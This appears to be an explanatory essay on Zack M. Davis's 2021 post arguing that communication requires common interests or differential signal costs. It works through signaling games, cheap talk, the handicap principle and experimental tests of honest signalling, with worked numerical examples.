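# Zack M. Davis on when honest communication is possible: common interests, signal costs and trust

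## The argument of the post and the model behind it

*Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* is a short essay about when one agent can learn anything from what another agent says or displays. Zack M. Davis, who writes mostly about language, categories and deception, published it on 26 March 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Davis argues that signals can carry information if sender and receiver want compatible things, or if a false signal costs the sender more than a true one. If neither condition holds, Davis argues, signals end up referring to nothing.

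The post relies on a model from game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, though it contains no mathematics. Davis explained the model in an earlier post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, where much of the reasoning that the 2021 post compresses into a sentence or two is easier to follow.

### The signaling game

A signaling game, or sender-receiver game, has two players. The sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. What each player earns depends on the state and the act, and in some versions on the signal too. A signal has no meaning at the start of the game, and can be anything the sender can vary and the receiver can detect, such as a sound or a flash of light.

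The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his 1969 book *Convention*, with an example from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere how the British troops are coming: one if by land, two if by sea. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, present this as a game with three states (the troops stay home, come by land or come by sea), three signals and three acts. Both men earn 8 if Revere's response fits the state and nothing if it doesn't. The signals' meanings are arbitrary, but the code works because each man expects the other to keep to it and both want the right warning to go out. Lewis called this kind of stable regularity a convention, and used "signaling system" for a code under which the act always fits the state.

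The smallest version has two equally likely states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2). Both players earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender has four possible rules: A in state 1 and B in state 2, the reverse, always A, or always B. The receiver also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of them the players always succeed, because the receiver reads the signals the way the sender uses them. In two more the receiver reads them backwards and the players always fail. In the remaining twelve the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, or both, and the pair succeeds half the time, as it would by guessing.

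Brian Skyrms, the philosopher who did most to develop Lewis's model, measures the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities of the states. Under a signaling system, signal A raises the probability of state 1 from ½ to 1. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calculates this information as log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit, enough to settle which of two states holds. If the sender pools, sending the same signal in both states, the probability stays at ½ and the signal carries zero bits.

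Lewis showed that such codes can be stable, but he assumed rational players who already know a good deal about each other. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce Lewis's signaling systems even in organisms with little or no psychology, and later extended the result to other processes that keep what succeeds and drop what fails. Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* combines this work with the measure of information just described.

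Trial and error is one of those processes, and Skyrms (2008) explains it with urns in *Signals*, a draft of that book. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked A and B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked with the two acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to that urn, and after a failure they leave the urns unchanged.

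Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In the first round the state is 1, the sender happens to draw A and the receiver act 1, and both add a ball of the kind they drew. When state 1 next comes up, the sender will choose A with probability 2/3, and on seeing A the receiver will choose act 1 with probability 2/3. Including the cases where the sender chooses B, the chance of success in state 1 has risen from 1/2 to 11/18, or about 0.61. In state 2 it has fallen to 5/12, or about 0.42, because A now tends to produce the wrong act there. When the players do succeed in state 2, they will have used B with probability 3/5, so B is more likely than A to gain the next ball in that state. The players are beginning to form a code that uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, only because their first success happened to use A in state 1.

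For this smallest game, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that the process reaches one of the two signaling systems with probability one. According to *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), the learners only need to remember their own experience and aspire to a better payoff. In *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014), Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues sketch why the proof works. Sender and receiver always succeed together, so the contents of the sender's urns determine the contents of the receiver's, and the process reduces to four numbers. These numbers can't cycle forever and must settle either at a signaling system or somewhere on a surface of pooling arrangements, and the probability of ending on that surface is zero.

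The guarantee doesn't extend far beyond this case, even when interests agree perfectly. If state 2 comes up nine times in ten, a receiver who always chooses act 2 already succeeds 90% of the time. Once the receiver ignores signals, the sender has no reason to keep them informative. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, reports that populations can get stuck in this way under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread when they do better than average. With three equally likely states, populations can also get stuck using one signal for two of them. In the 2021 post, Davis correctly writes that trial and error *can* discover a convention when interests align. In the earlier post, Davis writes without qualification that "a convention evolves", which is certain only in special cases.

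### A sender who profits from mistakes

Now change one thing. The receiver still earns 1 for matching the state, but the sender earns 1 when the receiver gets it wrong.

| State | Act | Common interest (sender, receiver) | Pure conflict (sender, receiver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the players begin with a working code, in which the sender signals A in state 1 and B in state 2. The receiver is right every time and the sender earns nothing. The sender does better by swapping the signals, which makes the receiver wrong every time. The receiver then does better by swapping how it interprets them, after which the sender does better by swapping the signals back. The players never reach a point where both are content to stay.

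Codes that use the signals probabilistically also fail. Let the sender use A with probability *p* in state 1 and with probability *q* in state 2. If *p* is larger than *q*, then A is evidence for state 1, and a receiver who acts on it will be right with probability ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2. The sender gets the rest, ½ − (*p* − *q*)/2. But the sender can always secure ½ by ignoring the state, since a receiver facing two equally likely states and an uninformative signal is right half the time whatever they do. So the sender gains by closing any gap between *p* and *q* that the receiver can use. (If *q* is larger, the same holds with the signals exchanged.) The only stable outcome has *p* equal to *q*, where the signal doesn't change the receiver's probabilities. This is the reasoning behind Davis's remark in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* that such a sender has an incentive to destroy any correlation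 the receiver could use.

Games like this one, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, are called constant-sum or zero-sum games. Planer and Godfrey-Smith write that codes the receiver uses appear to be impossible in all of them, though they know of no proof. The argument above proves most of this claim. In any constant-sum game, the sender can ignore the state, which limits the receiver to the payoff of the best uninformed guess. The receiver can always get that payoff by not listening. So in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own, the receiver gains nothing by listening. The only signals this doesn't rule out are ones that shift the receiver's probabilities without making any act better than the best uninformed one.

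Davis goes slightly further, writing that "No convention evolves, no information gets transferred." The first half is well supported, but the second holds at equilibrium, and a population need not be at equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe work on the replicator dynamics in which senders and receivers with completely opposed interests keep adjusting to one another indefinitely without settling. At any given moment the signals carry some information, because someone who knew the current mix of strategies could learn about the state from them, but no stable pairing of signals with states ever forms. That is enough for Davis's point about meaning, but the later claim in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (November 2021) that no information transfer at all could happen in a zero-sum game is too strong as it stands.

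### Perception and communication

The 2021 post begins with the example of a person seeing a rock. The person sees it because light reflects from it into the eye, and that light would have been different if the rock had been a different colour or absent. Only the receiver has to be adapted for this to work. Natural selection shaped eyes and brains to extract information from light, but it did not change the rock or the light, which behaved the same way before there were animals to see them.

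Learning about a rock from a written description requires more. The writer must see the rock, the writer and reader must share a language, and the writer must be inclined to use different words for a different rock. The sender, the signals and the receiver must all be suited to the task.

In both perception and communication, the observer receives something that varies with the state of the world. A rock has no payoffs, so the way it reflects light doesn't depend on what an observer does with the information. If a rock takes the sender's role in the model, only the receiver's urns change, and a receiver who learns the correlation can go on using it. A sender with interests, by contrast, may change its signals depending on how the receiver responds. Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat this mutual shaping as the core of communication, since the sender signals as it does because of how the receiver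 responds, and the receiver responds as it does because of how the sender signals. Mutual adjustment lets a shared code develop from nothing, but it also lets a hostile sender ruin one. They add that real cases fit the sender-receiver pattern to varying degrees, so Davis's line between perception and communication is probably better treated as two ends of a scale.

### The argument in steps

Davis doesn't number any premises. Set out in order, with the kind of support each one has, the argument runs as follows.

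1. **A signal has meaning only through a convention that pairs it with states of the world.** This is a definition. In the model, what a signal means is what it does to the receiver's probabilities, and that depends on when the sender sends it. Someone who thinks, with the philosopher Paul Grice, that meaning rests on what a speaker is trying to get across might want to start elsewhere. Skyrms replies that the model can absorb such intentions, since the state the sender observes may itself be "What I want to communicate".

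2. **A convention needs incentives to keep it: it lasts only if neither side gains by abandoning it.** The stability condition is the definition of an equilibrium. There is an empirical claim underneath, which is that behaviour does tend to follow payoffs. Davis understands "reward" mechanically, as whatever makes a behaviour happen more often, so the claim can be true of fireflies as well as people.

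3. **Common interest supplies those incentives.** This is a result in game theory. When the players earn the same payoffs, a signaling system is stable because anyone who departs from it alone earns less. That trial and error will find one is a separate result, certain in the two-state game with equal odds and only possible in many others.

4. **Diverging interests remove them.** Game theory supports this too, in the case of pure conflict worked through above. Whether a particular sender and receiver are in pure conflict is an empirical question.

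5. **Differential signal costs can restore them.** If sending a signal when it is false costs the sender more than sending it when it is true, a convention can hold even between adversaries, as with Davis's gazelle, which shows a cheetah its fitness by leaping. That such equilibria exist is again a mathematical result. Whether real animals and people pay costs of the right size is something biologists and economists have to measure.

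6. **So communication requires common interests or differential signal costs.** This is the conclusion, and the title of the post.

In the premises, common interest and differential costs are each sufficient to sustain a convention, whereas the title makes at least one of them necessary. To reach that conclusion, Davis also needs the premise that there is no third source of incentives. This follows almost directly from the model, where payoffs can depend only on the state, the act and the signal, so a sender's reason for keeping to a code has to come from either the acts it brings about or the costs of the signals. Applied outside the model, the premise is a large empirical claim. Davis relies on it at the end of the post when arguing that expensive-to-fake evidence is "the only way" for creatures with diverging interests to tell each other what they need to know, and that this makes signaling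 explanations of human behaviour, including virtue signaling, less cynical than they sound.

The premise about diverging interests is also loose. Davis writes that trial and error fails if the players' interests "diverge", and then explains this as the sender profiting when the receiver updates in the wrong direction. But interests can diverge even when the sender profits from only some of the receiver's mistakes. A seller may want a buyer to know exactly what a product does but be mistaken about how long it will last. The pure-conflict game covers only a sender who gains from every mistake, while most senders and receivers agree about some acts in some states and disagree about others.

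## How much common interest communication needs

Most senders and receivers agree about some acts and disagree about others. Skyrms built a small game of this mixed kind, with three equally likely states and three acts, and Davis discussed it at length in November 2021. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, attach a story to it. The senders are the females of a simple animal species, and each is terrestrial (state 1), amphibious (state 2) or purely aquatic (state 3). The receivers are males, who choose whether to mate on dry land (act 1), in the water (act 2) or on the beach (act 3). Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, gives the payoffs, with the sender's first:

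| State | Act 1 (land) | Act 2 (water) | Act 3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (terrestrial) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 (amphibious) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 (aquatic) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In state 3 both players want act 2. In states 1 and 2 the sender wants act 3, while the receiver would rather know which of the two states holds and choose act 1 or act 2 accordingly.

Suppose the sender uses one signal for both states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. A receiver who gets the shared signal knows that states 1 and 2 are equally likely. Choosing act 1 or act 2 would give the receiver 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5, while act 3 always gives 8. So the receiver chooses act 3, and the sender gets 10 instead of the 2 that full disclosure would have given. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Over the three states, the sender averages 10 and the receiver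 8.67, more than the 6.67 the receiver could get by ignoring signals and always choosing act 2.

In *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, Davis points out a second equilibrium, in which each state has its own signal. The receiver then gets 10 every time, while the sender averages only 4.67. The sender can't do better by changing its signals alone, because using state 1's signal in state 2 would lead the receiver to choose act 1, which would give the sender 0 instead of 2.

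The second code is more informative because its signals identify the state exactly (1.58 bits, against 0.92 for the pooling code). But the receiver chooses act 2 in both state 2 and state 3, so only 0.92 of those bits affect what the receiver does. Both codes therefore provide the same amount of information that affects action, but they separate different states, and the players disagree about which states to separate.

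The second code is also vulnerable if the players already share a language. A sender in state 1 or 2 could say "it's one of the first two". A receiver who believed this would choose act 3, and the sender would earn 10. A sender in state 3 would lose by saying it, so the receiver has good reason to believe it. In the bare model the sender can't do this, because a new signal has no meaning yet.

### Martínez's cooperative reading

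The pooled signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition, because it raises the probability of a state that doesn't hold and the sender gains by this at the receiver's expense. Martínez argues that "manipulation" is still the wrong description. On this view, sender and receiver are like the encoder and decoder of a communication channel that has to serve two users with different needs. The pooling code serves them well, since no other code gives either player more without giving the other less.

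Under the code that is best for the sender, the sender never separates states 1 and 2, while under the code that is best for the receiver, the receiver never performs act 3. Martínez argues that if withholding a distinction is manipulation, then so is withholding an act.

Martínez also constructs a compromise halfway between the two, with averages of 7.33 for the sender and 9.33 for the receiver. State 1 leads to act 3 in 70% of cases and state 2 leads to it in 30%. Some of its signals are still deceptive by Skyrms's definition. For example, the signal that prompts act 3 lowers the probability of state 2 from 33% to 30%, even when state 2 is the true state. Martínez concludes that the definition can't be a test for exploitation, because it classes signals as deceptive even in a code designed to be fair.

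The compromise isn't an equilibrium, as Martínez acknowledges, because in state 1 the sender would always choose the signal that leads to act 3. However, the players could reach the same averages by both watching the same coin and using the sender's favourite code on heads and the receiver's on tails. Each code is an equilibrium, so neither player would want to abandon it once the coin had landed. Davis accepts much of the symmetry Martínez describes, but still wants to distinguish signals shaped to reflect the world from signals shaped to control someone else's decisions.

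Whichever description is better, these players communicate even though they disagree about the best act in two of the three states and their signals are costless.

### How bias makes talk coarser

Economists use "cheap talk" for signals that are as easy to send when false as when true. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much information such signals can carry as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. In the standard example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants an act equal to the state, and the sender wants one higher by a fixed amount *b*, the sender's bias. A manager who tells head office how much money a project needs, and always wants a little more, is in roughly the sender's position.

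The manager can't credibly report an exact figure here. If head office took the figure at face value, the manager would add *b*. Head office would learn to subtract *b*, and the manager would then add more. A vague report can still be credible, because a manager who can only say "low" or "high" can't exaggerate by a little. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in.

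A sender exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, and this determines the size of the intervals. If both players' losses grow with the square of the error, the receiver answers each report with the midpoint of its interval, so the sender's preferred answer, the boundary plus *b*, must lie halfway between two midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and *N* intervals fit into the range only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 1/8, two fit: "low" covers 0 to 1/4 and "high" covers the rest. The receiver answers with 1/8 or 5/8, and a sender at 1/4, who wants 3/8, is indifferent between them. Three intervals need a bias below 1/12. At 1/4 or above, only one interval is left, and the receiver learns nothing from the sender's reports.

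Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, built a version for the laboratory. The state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chooses a whole number from 1 to 9. Each player can earn up to 110 points and loses more the further the act is from what they want. These are the most informative equilibria for the four biases they tested:

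| Sender's bias | States the sender separates | Correlation of state and act | Receiver's average | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all five | 1.00 | 110.0 | 106.2 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} and {5, 7, 9} | 0.87 | 95.4 | 89.5 |
| 2 | {1} and {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.71 | 87.4 | 72.4 |
| 4 | none | 0.00 | 71.6 | 29.5 |

The loss of communication hurts the sender too. If a sender with a bias of 4 always told the truth and the receiver always believed it, the receiver would get 110 points and the sender about 40 under the payoff formula, which is better for both than the last row. But a sender who was believed would gain by exaggerating, so the receiver can't safely believe the sender. In Davis's terms, these interests diverge, yet both players would benefit from a way to keep the sender honest.

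When Cai and Wang had people play the game, less information got through as the bias rose, and average payoffs were close to the predictions. But people revealed more than the theory allows. With a bias of 4, the message "5" should have carried no information. Yet the state was 1 in 44% of the cases where senders sent it and 9 in only 5%, and the average state was 3.25 instead of 5. The extra communication did not clearly decline over 31 rounds. Cai and Wang explain it largely by differences in how far ahead people think, with some senders telling the truth and some receivers believing them. The model seems to predict correctly that a larger bias reduces communication, but to underestimate how much people with opposed interests will tell each other.

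### From full agreement to none

Bias along a single line is a special kind of disagreement. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) define a measure, *C*, meant to apply to any small signaling game. For each state, they count the pairs of acts that the sender and receiver rank in opposite order. They average this count over the states and rescale it so that *C* is 1 when the rankings are identical in every state and 0 when they are reversed in every state. In Skyrms's game, the players disagree about one pair in state 1, one in state 2 and none in state 3. That is two pairs out of nine, so *C* is 7/9, or about 0.78.

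With three equally likely states and three acts, *C* can take ten values. For each value, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games with random whole-number payoffs from 0 to 99, and searched each by computer for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. The search can miss equilibria, so the counts may be too low. At the lowest values of *C*, a small minority of games had such an equilibrium, and the share rose with each increase in *C*.

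Even at full common interest, the share can't go much above eight in nine, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state and the receiver has nothing to learn. Common interest is therefore not enough by itself, since the receiver's best act must also depend on the state.

The surprise was at the bottom of the scale, where a few games with *C* equal to 0 had informative equilibria. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example:

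| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

In every state, the sender's favourite act is the receiver's least favourite. Yet the following strategies form an equilibrium. The sender uses signal A in state 1 and signal B in state 3, and flips a coin between them in state 2. When the receiver sees A, it chooses act 1. When it sees B, it chooses act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

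A receiver who sees A knows that the state is probably 1, where act 3 would give the receiver 6. But there is a one-in-three chance that the state is 2, where act 3 gives nothing, so act 3 averages 4 and act 1 averages 4.67. The ambiguity protects the sender from exploitation, and the acts still carry 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information about the state.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the players' average payoffs at the equilibrium, 3 for the sender and 3.33 for the receiver, are exactly what they would earn if the receiver ignored every signal and always chose act 1. The players also have some common interest that *C* doesn't capture, since in state 1, act 1 is nearly as good for each of them as their best act.

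Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a stricter measure to catch such cases, one that also depends on whether the players agree about which acts are better than the average for each state. They found an informative equilibrium with zero common interest even on that measure. In their example, the receiver averages 5.05 with the signals and 5 without them. They report that some other cases are less fragile than these two, and they don't claim that any exist in constant-sum games.

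An equilibrium can exist without any population reaching it, so Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, simulated populations of senders and receivers under the replicator dynamics. They again used 1,500 games at each level of *C*, with 1,000 random starting points for each game. Common interest predicted the outcome about as well as before. The share of runs that ended in communication had a correlation of 0.999 with the earlier share of games with informative equilibria.

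At zero common interest, about 2% of half a million runs still had communication when the simulation stopped, but none was settling at an equilibrium. In most of these runs the populations cycled, with receivers exploiting whatever the signals revealed and senders changing their signals in response. In one game the pattern looked chaotic, and the sender was perfectly informative about half the time. That result depended on strategies returning after they had become extremely rare, and the perfect codes no longer appeared when the simulation removed any strategy whose share fell below one in ten billion. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith let mutation keep reintroducing strategies, no run at zero common interest ended in communication. The lowest level of common interest at which any population settled at an informative equilibrium was 0.22.

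The word "requires" in Davis's title is too strong if "common interests" means interests that match. Skyrms's players, and a manager with a small bias, communicate without matching interests or costly signals. If it means some overlap, the title is very nearly right. The exceptions depend on measuring overlap by how the players rank acts within each state. They are rare, populations in the simulations didn't settle at them, and the receiver gains almost nothing from them in the two worked examples. In a constant-sum game, the receiver gains nothing by listening. Between complete agreement and complete conflict, common interest limits how much the players can communicate and which distinctions they can convey, which is a more useful claim than a yes-or-no condition.

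### Can most sentences be lies?

Davis also claims that no language could consist mostly of lies, because nobody could then learn what its sentences were supposed to mean. A commenter on the post gave a counterexample. Suppose people name a rock's true colour 40% of the time and a random false colour the other 60%. Most descriptions are then false, but a listener can still learn from them.

Whether this works depends on the number of colours. Suppose there are *k* equally likely colours and a share *h* of reports are honest. By symmetry, when someone says "red", the rock is red with probability *h*, and each other colour has probability (1 − *h*)/(*k* − 1). The named colour is more likely than any other when *h* > (1 − *h*)/(*k* − 1), which simplifies to *h* > 1/*k*.

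With ten colours and 40% honesty, hearing "red" raises the probability that the rock is red from 10% to 40% and lowers every other colour to about 6.7%. The report carries about 0.45 bits, compared with 3.32 under perfect honesty. With three colours, it still slightly favours the named colour, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. With two colours, a liar who sees a blue rock has to say "red", so hearing "red" means a 60% chance that the rock is blue, and a sensible listener believes the opposite of what people say.

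The commenter's arrangement can even be stable. Suppose 40% of speakers want the listener to guess right and 60% want a wrong guess. With ten colours, the listener does best by guessing the named colour, the first group by naming the true one, and the second group by naming any false one. With two colours, the listener would switch to guessing the opposite of what was named. The honest speakers would then have to switch their words to be understood, and the liars would follow them, as in the game of pure conflict.

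It also matters that the lies are scattered. If there are ten colours but liars always call red rocks "blue", and have a fixed false name for every other colour too, then "blue" goes with red rocks 60% of the time, and a child learning the language would conclude that it means red. Davis raised a version of this problem in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, where a speaker says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. In the signaling model, the word just means a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2, and nothing marks the fifth use as a lie. For a word to keep its ordinary meaning among equally likely states, the true uses have to outnumber each kind of false use, but not all the false uses together. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), Martínez presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without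 undermining the transfer of information.

Philosophers were arguing about a stronger version of Davis's claim long before he made it. Immanuel Kant held that lying whenever it was to one's advantage would be self-defeating if everyone did it. Skyrms thought he had refuted this with a variant of the three-state game in which every signal is deceptive by his definition, yet the players are at an equilibrium. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replies that these signals only leave the receiver knowing less than they could have known, which Kant wouldn't have counted as deception. Fallis adds that Skyrms's refutation succeeds if deception includes keeping someone from learning the truth, a broader sense defended by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan.

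Fallis and Lewis explain the difference with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty. The probability for each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though one of them is also empty, but nobody would say that the third cup had misled you. The pooled signal in Skyrms's game shifts the receiver's probabilities in the same way, by ruling out state 3.

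Information theory supports a version of Kant's claim for receivers who have adapted to the signals they get. A signal changes the logarithm of the probability that such a receiver gives to the true state. Averaged over all states and signals, this change equals the information the signals carry about the state, which is never negative. Individual signals can still mislead, as "red" does whenever the rock is green. But signals can't mislead on average unless the receiver has misjudged how senders use them, for instance because the senders recently changed their habits.

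## How differing costs can keep signals honest

The second condition in Davis's title covers senders who would gain by misleading the receiver. The 2021 post illustrates it with gazelles and a cheetah. If gazelles could send the cheetah messages by telegraph, every gazelle would send "I'm too fast for you", because a slow gazelle has at least as much reason to send it as a fast one. The cheetah would therefore have no reason to listen. But a fit gazelle can also leap high with its legs stiffened, and a weak or injured one can't leap as high, so the cheetah can take a high leap as evidence that the gazelle is fit.

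### When a leap separates fast from slow

Suppose that being believed, and so avoiding a chase, is worth *B* to any gazelle. Leaping costs energy and time, and costs a slow gazelle more than a fast one. If the cheetah chases only the gazelles that don't leap, a fast gazelle gains by leaping when its cost is below *B*, and a slow one loses by leaping when its cost is above *B*. So the leap separates them when:

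cost to the fast < *B* < cost to the slow

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *B* is 10 and that leaping costs a fast gazelle 2 and a slow one 15. A fast gazelle gains 8 by leaping, while a slow one would lose 5. The cheetah benefits too. Suppose half the gazelles are fast, and that the cheetah gains 6 by chasing a slow one and loses 3 by chasing a fast one. Without signals, it would chase every gazelle and average 1.5 per gazelle. If it spares the leapers, it averages 3 per gazelle, counting those it spares.

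A cost that is equal for both kinds of gazelle can't keep the signal honest, however high it is. If the cheetah trusts the signal, every gazelle will leap when leaping costs 2, and none will when it costs 15. The only exception is when leaping and not leaping are equally good for a gazelle, and even then neither kind has a reason to behave differently from the other.

A cost difference too small to keep signals fully honest can still support some communication. Suppose leaping costs a slow gazelle 6. In one equilibrium, fast gazelles always leap, slow ones leap half the time, and the cheetah chases 40% of leapers. A slow gazelle that leaps avoids a chase 60% of the time, and that benefit exactly offsets the cost of 6. Seeing a leap raises the cheetah's estimate of the probability that a gazelle is fast from 1/2 to 2/3, but its average payoff is still 1.5, the same as without signals. *Communication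 without common interest* (2020) describes a laboratory test of this kind of situation, in which people communicated partially even though the signal cost was too low to align their interests.

Using the same *B* for both gazelles is a simplification, because a slow gazelle probably has more to lose from a chase. Each gazelle's decision depends on how its cost compares with its own benefit, so if avoiding a chase is worth 20 to the slow gazelle, it will leap even at a cost of 15. Equal costs can also keep signals honest if the honest signaller has more to gain. Suppose begging costs any chick 5, because the noise attracts predators, and a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 2 to a well-fed one. Only the hungry chick will beg. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, treats such "differential benefits" as a separate route to honesty. Taken literally, Davis's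 title omits this route, since begging costs the same whether or not the chick is hungry.

A fast gazelle and a cheetah are adversaries, but they share an interest in avoiding a chase. In the pure-conflict game described earlier, by contrast, the sender never wants the receiver to know the state. Heavy costs might stop that sender from lying, but it could stay silent instead. If silence has no cost, the sender can always do at least as well as it would with an uninformed receiver, so the receiver still gains nothing by listening. Costs on false signals therefore help only if some senders, in some states, want the receiver to know the truth, or if silence is also costly, as when a witness is fined for refusing to testify.

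### Diplomas and peacocks' tails

The economist Michael Spence worked out the separating condition in a 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is, but they can see a diploma. In Spence's example, employers pay 2 to applicants they believe to be productive and 1 to the rest. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. If a diploma takes between 1 and 2 units, it costs the less productive group more than the extra pay and the more productive group less. Employers can then use the diploma to identify the productive applicants, even if the education taught them nothing.

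A signal separates able people from less able people only as long as it costs the less able more. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a market in which less able people using AI can produce polished work at a lower cost than able people working by hand. Able people can then separate themselves at a lower cost by using evidence that is harder to substitute. Up to a point, having more of this evidence reduces the amount of polish they need.

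The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a handicap that demonstrates the bird's quality, because only a fit male can survive with it. He later argued that the waste itself makes the signal reliable. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. In Grafen's example, a male's chance of survival is *q*ᵃ, where *q* is his quality (between 0 and 1) and *a* is the size of his display. One more unit of display leaves a male of quality 0.8 with 80% of his previous chance of survival, and a male of quality 0.4 with only 40%. If it also raises each male's mating success by 50%, the first male's fitness (survival multiplied by mating success) rises by 20%, while the second's falls by 40%.

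The handicap principle became the standard explanation of honest signals. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how this happened and argue that the principle is wrong. Grafen's model works because extra display affects different males differently, and this doesn't require the honest male's display to be wasteful, or even costly.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

Davis relies on a result from Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), who showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest signals can be free. In their simplest example, signalling any quality up to one's own costs nothing, and signalling a higher quality is fatal. Every sender therefore signals its true quality at no cost. The penalty for exaggerating keeps senders honest, so measuring only the costs they actually incur would not explain their honesty.

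The cost doesn't have to be so drastic. A sender considering a slight exaggeration will compare the extra benefit with the extra cost. Honesty is the best choice only if cost rises as fast as benefit at the truthful signal and, beyond it, the total extra cost outweighs the total extra benefit. This fixes how steep the cost is at the truthful signal, but not how high. The cost can stay near zero for all weaker signals and rise sharply just before the truthful one.

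Lachmann and colleagues built cost functions of this shape for the two best-known models in the field. One was Godfray's 1991 model of begging, in which food for one chick leaves a parent with less for its later offspring. Chick quality runs from 0.5 to 2.5, with lower numbers meaning hungrier. By their formulas, a parent does best to give a chick of quality 1 about 2.5 units of food, while the chick, which also benefits somewhat from its siblings' survival, would do best with about 3.2. The chick could gain at most about 0.012 by exaggerating, on a scale where unlimited food is worth 1, so the threat of a small additional cost is enough to keep it honest. In their version, the cost of honest signaling to a chick is less than 0.001. In a game like Grafen's, they kept the cost of honest signals below 0.01.

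Godfray assumed that a given amount of begging costs every chick the same, and under that assumption honest begging has to be costly. Lachmann and colleagues let the cost depend on the chick's condition, which allowed honest begging to be free. They don't expect free signals everywhere, because physiology may not allow the cost to rise abruptly enough at the right point.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general formula for the cost functions that keep signals honest in models of this type. The cost of the truthful signal can be zero or even negative, meaning that an honest sender gains from signalling even before anyone responds. Honesty depends on how the sender's payoff changes when the sender deviates from that signal.

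In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this with 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly assigned each sender high or low quality. Every sender wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, while receivers earned money by giving the prize to high-quality senders and refusing it to the others. The experimenters varied how much more one signal cost than the other.

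| Extra cost to low-quality senders | Extra cost to high-quality senders | Signals that matched the sender's quality | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 200 | 71% | 58% |

Only the last row meets the separating condition, because 1,200 lies between 200 and 1,500. The experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal, got it free or received money for using it, but this did not significantly affect honesty. The results therefore favour the theory over the handicap principle, though 58% is not far above the 50% receivers would get by guessing. Even in the last rounds, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the signal that would have identified them.

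The theory is harder to test on wild animals because honest animals never incur the cost that matters. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* found no harm from intense begging, but notes that costs might appear only when chicks beg more than their hunger warrants, and well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily. *Maynard Smith revisited* cites an experiment on blue jays in which honesty persisted when signals had a high cost and disappeared when the cost was low. This is evidence that costs matter, but it fits both theories if the high cost made lying unprofitable.

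Honest signals can also be vague. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, found that starling chicks in wild nests begged more intensely the longer they had gone without food. But posture and calls together reduced uncertainty about a chick's time without food by less than 5%, and begging reliably distinguished only the extremes of hunger.

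### Penalties and the need to detect lies

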